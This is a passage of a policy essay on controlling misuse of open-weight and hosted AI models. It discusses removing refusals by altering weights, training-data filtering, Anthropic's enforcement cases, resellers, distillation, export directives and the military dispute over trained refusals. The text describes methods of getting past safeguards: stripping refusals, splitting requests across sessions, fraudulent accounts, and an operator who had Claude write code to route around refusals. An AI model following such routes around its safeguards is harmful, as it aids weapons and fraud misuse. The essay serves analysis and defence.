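However, this training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves much of what it has learned in place. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still encode the answer in its weights. Someone who alters the weights to stop the refusals does not have to teach the model anything about poisons.

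Removing a downloaded model's safeguards has become cheap. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, found that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this work once needed a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. His company sells protection against such threats, so he has some reason to stress them, but the tenfold rise supports his account.

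The 6,000 figure counts files, not people or crimes. Many of the files are probably different sizes and versions of the same few models, and some have hardly any users. The figure also leaves out models altered by other methods, although researchers at a US government-backed counterterrorism centre found that those were less common on Hugging Face. Someone with a $400 laptop can alter only a small model. K3 is far too big for such a laptop, so altering it takes rented hardware and more expertise.

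The extra difficulty of altering K3 may protect less than it seems to, because only one person has to alter the model and share the result. Everyone else still needs the hardware to run the altered version, but not the skill to make it.

Many people want these models for legitimate reasons. Ordinary users complain about chatbots that refuse harmless questions. Schwartz himself mentions cybersecurity research, and a scientist at the counterterrorism centre suggested that police could use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI models are tools, and objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone else. That objection has some force when a model refuses to discuss a political topic or write an erotic story, but much less when it refuses to help with a bomb, because most people would agree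 with the companies there.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its safeguards, even if the new data contains no harmful examples. According to Help Net Security's account of the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions might therefore never notice that it has become easier to misuse. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, because tests cannot prove that a file is the one its developer published.

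Researchers are trying to train models to make their safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can at best make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome. On this view, a good safeguard takes an attacker a lot of time, data and computing power to undo, whereas most trained refusals take very little.

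### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Language models learn most of what they know during pretraining, the long first stage in which they process trillions of tokens of text. If a developer removes texts about making biological weapons beforehand, the model should know less about the subject, and an attacker who removes its refusals should learn less from it. Casper and colleagues say that removing knowledge is much harder once a model has learned it.

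The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter could handle a very large collection because a quick check picked out possibly dangerous documents and a slower one examined only those more closely.

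They then tested each model on questions used as a proxy for the knowledge a weapons maker would need. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining. An attacker needs far less text just to stop a model from refusing requests.

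Filtering has limits even in these favourable conditions. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so a person who already had the right documents could get help understanding them. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the models, but it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion weights, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need much stricter filtering.

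Other results are mixed. One team found that filtering had not worked for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how carefully a developer filters, but they find the details hard to compare because companies rarely publish how much data they removed. They judge that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and that it has not worked well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. They consider hacking an open question because attackers need much of the same knowledge as programmers and defenders.

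### What Moonshot filtered from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made a large-scale attempt to filter hacking skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of additional training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, traces the improvement to security texts in the general training material and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it intended to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The Indian Express quotes the company's aim as "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

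Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code, a short hint and three attempts to build an exploit that lets it run any code on the target. The software's normal defences stay on. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

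| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it prevented only a small part of the improvement from the extra training. That training raised the unfiltered version's score about 57 points above K3's, and filtering reduced the gain by fewer than 10 points. People who download K3.1 Pro still get a model that is far better at hacking than K3, which it replaces.

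Such a modest effect makes sense because Moonshot filtered only the later training, after K3 had already learned from whatever security material its pretraining data contained, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Hacking skill also builds on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A model that can find its way through a large program and fix its errors already has much of the skill needed to attack one.

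Moonshot has not reported what happens if someone gives the released model the missing training. There is reason to expect that it would recover the lost skill, since the unfiltered version learned to solve 90.5% of the tasks from the same starting point. An attacker would need suitable exercises and enough hardware to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which is much more demanding than running one. A criminal gang might not bother for 9.5 percentage points, but a state hacking agency has the means and may already have the exercises. Repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack on K3.1 Pro would show how much of the gap further training closes.

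### The clause and the filter compared

K3.1 Pro's commercial clause applies to large hosts, so it does not affect a gang that rents a machine for its own use. The filtering of the model's training data does affect the gang, because every copy has the same weights. The gang cannot avoid the filtering by using a false name, finding another copy or deleting the licence. It would have to retrain the model or choose a different one.

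Filtering also weakens the model as much for a hospital's security team looking for flaws in its own software as for a gang trying to attack the hospital. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, particularly organisations with old software that nobody checks, but its filter takes some of that help away. A licence could allow the security team's use and forbid the gang's, but the gang would ignore it. A developer that keeps its weights private can enforce the distinction, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos.

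The easiest way around the filter is to use a different model. Moonshot itself reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already better at these tasks than the released K3.1 Pro, so a gang that cared about the difference could use V4.1-Flash instead. This supports Moonshot's claim that its release did not advance the frontier, but it also means that one company's filtering achieves little while a rival releases a more capable model.

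Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that the model remained behind closed models that had been on public sale for at least three months. But those closed models have filters and account checks, and K3.1 Pro does not, so a criminal may get more hacking help from the weaker model. Moonshot's principle also sets no upper limit on the hacking skills an open model can have. Each time a closed model improves, the next open release can improve too, so the principle only delays the spread of those skills by some months.

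## Hosted access: control without releasing the weights

MiniMax's licence for M3 and Anthropic's usage policy for Claude both forbid weapons work. To enforce its rule against someone running M3 on a private machine, MiniMax has to learn of the violation, find the person and persuade a court. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can notice a forbidden request as it arrives, refuse it, and close the account the same day. It doesn't have to prove that it owns the weights, because the user never gets them.

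### How a provider enforces its own terms

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over military use of Claude, describes three layers of protection in the version that Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended, runs separate safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to the usage policy, which is the only licence term among the three.

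Enforcement often starts with a classifier, a filter that scores requests for signs of a particular danger. A high score can block the request and lead investigators to check the user's other activity and any linked accounts. They can then ban all the accounts involved. The provider can also change the service afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers misuse of Claude over the previous eight months, describes new classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

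A provider can close an account on suspicion, without meeting a court's standard of proof, wherever the user lives. Providers do this often. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only the cases with enough detail to analyse. This freedom makes mistakes harder to correct, since a wrongly banned user may have nobody to appeal to except the provider.

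A ban also cannot take back help that the user has already received. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

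### Biology research on Claude

The September report includes five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study mutations that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

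Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company does not sell it. The platform sent their traffic through servers in the United States and hid the content by using a "zero data retention" service, which keeps no record of what customers write. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

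The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. It changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of this code, because the operator had described the change as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic later found that Claude had helped to edit the chikungunya project's research papers and other outputs, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The classifier had stopped the grant request, but neither it nor the bans had stopped the project.

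In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is probably the best result for the classifiers among the five cases, though it depended on the older models being poor at biology.

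The other three projects met little resistance. In one, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifier let it through because the application focused on weakening the virus. The other two researchers used Claude to design or alter venoms and toxins for what they said were largely medical purposes, and one of them told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new molecules.

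Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from a region it does not serve, so it did not have to show that the research was for weapons. A rule about location is much easier to apply than a rule about purpose, and a provider that can see the traffic can enforce whichever rule it can prove was broken.

The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* fits the chikungunya request better than the other cases. Anthropic could read what the researchers wrote but could not see their laboratories or their superiors' plans. In the chikungunya case, it inferred from the research documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. It withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries to avoid exposing people who may have done nothing wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot check its judgement.

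Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to limit them to programmes that check who the user is and to keep enough data to detect misuse. This would put the strongest biology models under the restricted hosted access that Anthropic already uses for Mythos. Scientists without a well-known employer would probably find it harder to get access.

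### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau runs the American system of export licences. Its order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Late that day, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

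The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable 5 had safeguards limiting its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

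The order applied only to foreigners, but the operator of a hosted service normally knows a customer's email address and payment card, not their citizenship. An American company with an account may also have foreign staff. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which users it could still serve, so Americans lost access too.

The directive depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. Under US rules, an export can be the shipment or transmission of a controlled item to another country, or the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Because the second kind, called a "deemed export", counts, the directive could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

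It is much less clear that a customer who uses a hosted model receives the model. Someone in Paris who used Fable 5 sent a question to a server and got text back, while the weights stayed with Anthropic and its cloud partners. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had said that a company that lets foreigners use its computers over the internet provides a service and does not export anything merely by doing so. On that reasoning, Anthropic would have needed a licence only if a particular answer contained controlled technology.

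The government's best argument is practical. A foreign hacker who can direct Mythos to find software flaws gets much of the benefit of having the weights, at least until someone closes the account. If export controls exist to keep a capability from particular people, it may seem arbitrary to control the weights but not hosted access. But this reasoning has no obvious limit, because many other online services give foreign customers useful technical abilities. Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

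The dispute ended before anyone settled this question. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. He included deemed exports, so the department's language still treated access to the models as a transfer of them, even as it withdrew the requirement.

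Anthropic now offers successors to both models, Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 mainly to vetted security teams. The company can also require users to prove their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve.

For 18 days, customers who had built products on Fable 5 had to use something else. The disruption was smaller because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Security teams that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost their strongest tool from Anthropic, but attackers running open-weight models were unaffected.

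No government could have done this to Kimi K3 after its release, because every downloaded copy would have kept working. A hospital that cannot tolerate an 18-day interruption might reasonably prefer a model that nobody can switch off, and a criminal might choose it for the same reason.

### False accounts and resold access

A provider can ban an account, but the same person can open another. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. This has created a market for resellers, sometimes called "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then sell access to people who could not otherwise get it. Some also use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider.

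Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller spread requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic could not cut it off at a single point. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The reseller also mixed suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to detect.

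Resale can make it hard to tell who the user is, even when the provider can read every message. The poxvirus grant came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. These customers at first looked to Anthropic like the users of one account. The company linked the reseller to fraud through technical traces, including internet addresses also used by accounts it had already banned.

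A stolen key is worse because it belongs to a real customer with a good record. Anthropic found that criminals stole a key from a company they had hacked and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A provider may also know who its user is without knowing what they are using the model for. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in the studio's instructions to the model showed that the apps' users were paying to talk to someone they thought was real. Anthropic had to link many accounts and look at the apps to understand the fraud.

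Identity checks would make these schemes more expensive, but honest users who want to discuss an illness or a workplace dispute may not want to send a passport to an AI company. Anthropic therefore asks for verification mainly when it sees signs of abuse, so a careful reseller can try to avoid triggering the request.

### Distillation

A hosted service can also leak some of a model's abilities, because another developer can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. That developer still needs a model to start from and the computing power to train it. It does not get the original model's weights, and the result is a different model that imitates the original best on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

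On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude in breach of its terms. It said they had used approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts. Hundreds of accounts would send tens of thousands of slightly different versions of the same request, all aimed at one narrow ability such as coding or using software tools. Accounts also shared payment methods and were active at the same times.

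Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies using IP addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before it ended. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

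Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but it has some support.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the accusations. An earlier Fortune article (2026) discussed where standard industry practice ends and wrongdoing begins. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during July talks with the United States. It also reported that people who know the Chinese developers described distillation as only one of several reasons for their progress.

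Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. That distinction is sound, since using a stolen payment card is wrong whatever the purpose. The complaint about permission is more awkward, because the AI industry has trained its own models on other people's websites, often against the sites' terms. Henderson and Lemley also expected bans on training rival models to do worse in American courts than other restrictions. Anthropic listed its responses as better detection, stricter account checks, cooperation with other companies and product changes, but did not include a lawsuit.

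These measures did not stop the campaigns. In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one group and moved its traffic to a second group when Anthropic banned the first. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, but the bans did not make distillation too expensive for a large company.

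Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably connected to the Chinese military. Anthropic's usage policy could hardly deter someone who thought they were using another company's model.

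Stronger safeguards somewhat limited what the developers could take. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Anthropic has detected no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but vetting probably stops anyone from opening the thousands of accounts that a large campaign needs.

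A distilled model lacks the original's safeguards, and its maker may release the weights. Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either, because it learns to reason better in general. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and uses distillation to argue for them, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is plausible, though, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after the company removed the security exercises from its later training.

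### The dispute with the Department of War

In Anthropic's disagreement with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, the two parties knew each other and had lawyers, and the weights were never public. Even so, Anthropic could not technically enforce the terms because it did not run the service.

Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control.

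The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy a "purely contractual limit". Its order of 27 August 2026 shows how much less control Anthropic had over Claude Gov than over the public service.

| Control | Claude as sold to the public | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests | Anthropic trains the model before delivery |
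| Live safeguards | Detect harmful use and can sometimes stop it | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Access to prompts | Anthropic can investigate suspected misuse | Anthropic cannot see them |
| Switching off | Anthropic can do it, as it did with Fable 5 | Anthropic cannot |
| Usage policy | Full policy | Fewer restrictions, including the two disputed ones |

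The models on the department's systems do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot update them as a software company updates a program. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told an appeals court it had no "kill switch". If the department had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have received no warning, and the only possible obstacle would have been any refusals the model had learned in training.

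In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" and remove its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Defence officials replied that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026 and threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

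Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

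Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge first suspended the measures and then, in August, ruled that the main ones were illegal. In the earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the judge noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop buying Claude, but the government had gone much further. The judge found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law at issue covered sabotage by an adversary, not an openly stated disagreement about contract terms.

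On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result under the second law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent national security work. The vote was 2–1, and the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

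The two courts drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California order discusses what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the public version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The California judge saw no sign of sabotage, but the appeals court thought that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

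The appeals court's reasoning is troubling for developers because trained refusals are the one control that remains in the model after delivery. A trained refusal might stop Claude Gov from carrying out mass surveillance, which a contract term cannot do. The court accepted the possibility of such refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier. The department's fear is also reasonable, since an army cannot easily plan around software that may refuse an order.

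On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic's terms had given it the right to object to two uses of its model, and its main practical power was to refuse to supply the model on other terms.

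## What the record of misuse shows

Military work, sexual deepfakes and cybercrime are the best-documented misuses of models with downloadable weights. The relevant questions for each are whether the licence forbade the use, whether the licence had any effect, and whether the developer could have prevented the misuse by withholding the weights.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about a chatbot for military intelligence work. Two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and four at two universities in Beijing. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fine-tuned a Meta model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects, which they had collected from the internet. They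 called the result ChatBIT. "Open-source intelligence" here means information from public sources, such as news reports, and is unrelated to open-source software.

The paper became news on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported on it. Accounts differ on which Meta model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, say it was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mixes up the two models, describing the researchers' model as based on Llama 2 but citing the paper that introduced the first LLaMA. The news site OODA Loop, in its summary of the Reuters story, calls the Meta model only "Llama 13B".

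The researchers almost certainly used the first LLaMA rather than the second generation, which also included a 13-billion-weight model. In their abstract, they call the base model "LLaMA-13B", with the capital letters that Meta used only for the first version. They also compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other researchers had built from the first LLaMA.

The difference matters because Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 but gave the first LLaMA only to approved applicants, although its files leaked in March 2023. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports how the researchers got their copy. Meta might have approved an application from one of the universities, but by 2024 the researchers could have downloaded the model from Hugging Face without asking.

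Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The ban that Reuters quoted, on "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", comes from the policy for Llama 2 and later versions, whereas Meta had offered the first LLaMA for non-commercial research. Whichever terms applied, the researchers do not seem to have worried about them, since they published under their own names in a journal from a Chinese military university.

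ChatBIT does not seem to have been very useful. It beat Vicuna-13B by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on four standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Vicuna was a general chatbot with no special training in military subjects, so a small lead is unsurprising. Cheung cites a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong, but an analyst could have looked up the answer.

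Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning builds on what a model has already learned and needs far less data. But dialogue collected online is very unlikely to have taught ChatBIT any military secrets. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

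Other Chinese defence researchers used Llama 2 for work closer to combat. Cheung describes a study at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which the model helped choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this improved the jamming strategy's score by about 25–31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Meta's published terms clearly prohibited this work, and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers".

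Meta could have prevented these particular projects by never releasing the weights, but the PLA had other models to choose from. A Meta spokesperson called the role of one "outdated" American model "irrelevant" given China's spending on AI, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), Dawn's longer copy of the Reuters story. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the security company Recorded Future (2025) supports the general point. It judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools from a mixture of open and proprietary models. The developers of these models included DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba in China, and Meta, OpenAI and BigScience abroad, whose BLOOM model has a licence with use restrictions. OpenAI kept the weights of its main models private at the time, so keeping weights private may not have shut out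 the PLA completely either.

Meta's ban probably had more effect on American companies than on the Chinese researchers, who had gone ahead without Meta's permission. In November 2024 Meta announced that US government agencies and their private partners could use Llama for national security. According to heise's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*, the partners included Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Oracle, and Oracle was adapting the model to help with aircraft maintenance documents. Companies like these have lawyers who read licences, so they had reason to want Meta's permission before selling such products.

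### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person that looks or sounds authentic. People can make deepfake images by fine-tuning an image model on photographs of their target. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, saved in a separate file. Anyone with the base model can download that file and generate as many pictures of the person as they like.

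In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted these files on two public sites. Their main source was Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439 model variants there that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80% of the variants were LoRA files.

The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, the two most popular families of open image models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from names and descriptions that just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people. Of those, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one woman labelled as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

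Making such a file is easy. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised that it took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Almost half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" variant had uploaded only one, but one user had uploaded 975.

These figures do not measure how many sexual images people made. A downloader might make thousands of images or none, and not all of the variants were meant for sexual content. The label "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the Civitai celebrity variants and "nude" on 0.2%, though some uploaders probably avoided explicit labels to stay within the rules. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. They could not count files kept private or shared in closed groups.

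The licence for Stable Diffusion forbids exploitation and the misuse of personal data, so it probably covers sexual deepfakes made without consent. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [dev], the most widely used Flux model in the study, for non-commercial use only. That restriction could apply to a company that sells fake nudes, but most uploaders on Civitai were not there mainly for money. Users there can tip each other, and the tips for all the celebrity variants came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per variant. There is little sign that either licence slowed the uploads, which reached almost 2,400 a month in December 2024.

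The sites' own rules had more effect where the sites enforced them. Hugging Face forbids content published without the consent of the people it depicts. Civitai's rules on real people mainly concern the pictures displayed on the site, so someone could upload a model of an actress if the sample images were decent. The researchers found 197 deepfake variants on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. Civitai's specialist audience might explain part of the difference. But Civitai also bans photorealistic models of children, and the researchers found none there. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for child abuse material and removing between five and ten a month. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people who want such models usually share them in more private places, so a site's enforcement probably drives some of this activity elsewhere.

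Keeping the weights private would have made a larger difference here than in the ChatBIT case. Training a LoRA file on somebody's face requires access to the model's weights, or a host that will do the training. Hosted image generators can refuse to depict real people and check each picture before delivering it. Hawkins and colleagues say this often makes non-consensual images harder to produce with closed models.

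Keeping a model's weights private helps prevent misuse only if the provider chooses to use the control this gives it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind sexualised deepfakes, cites an NBC News report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over such images. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own servers. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the abuse, but it left one company for Apple to put pressure on, whereas nobody could put the same pressure on everyone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion.

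### Cybercrime

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These frameworks are programs that direct AI agents through the steps of an attack. ARTEX is attracting the most attention.

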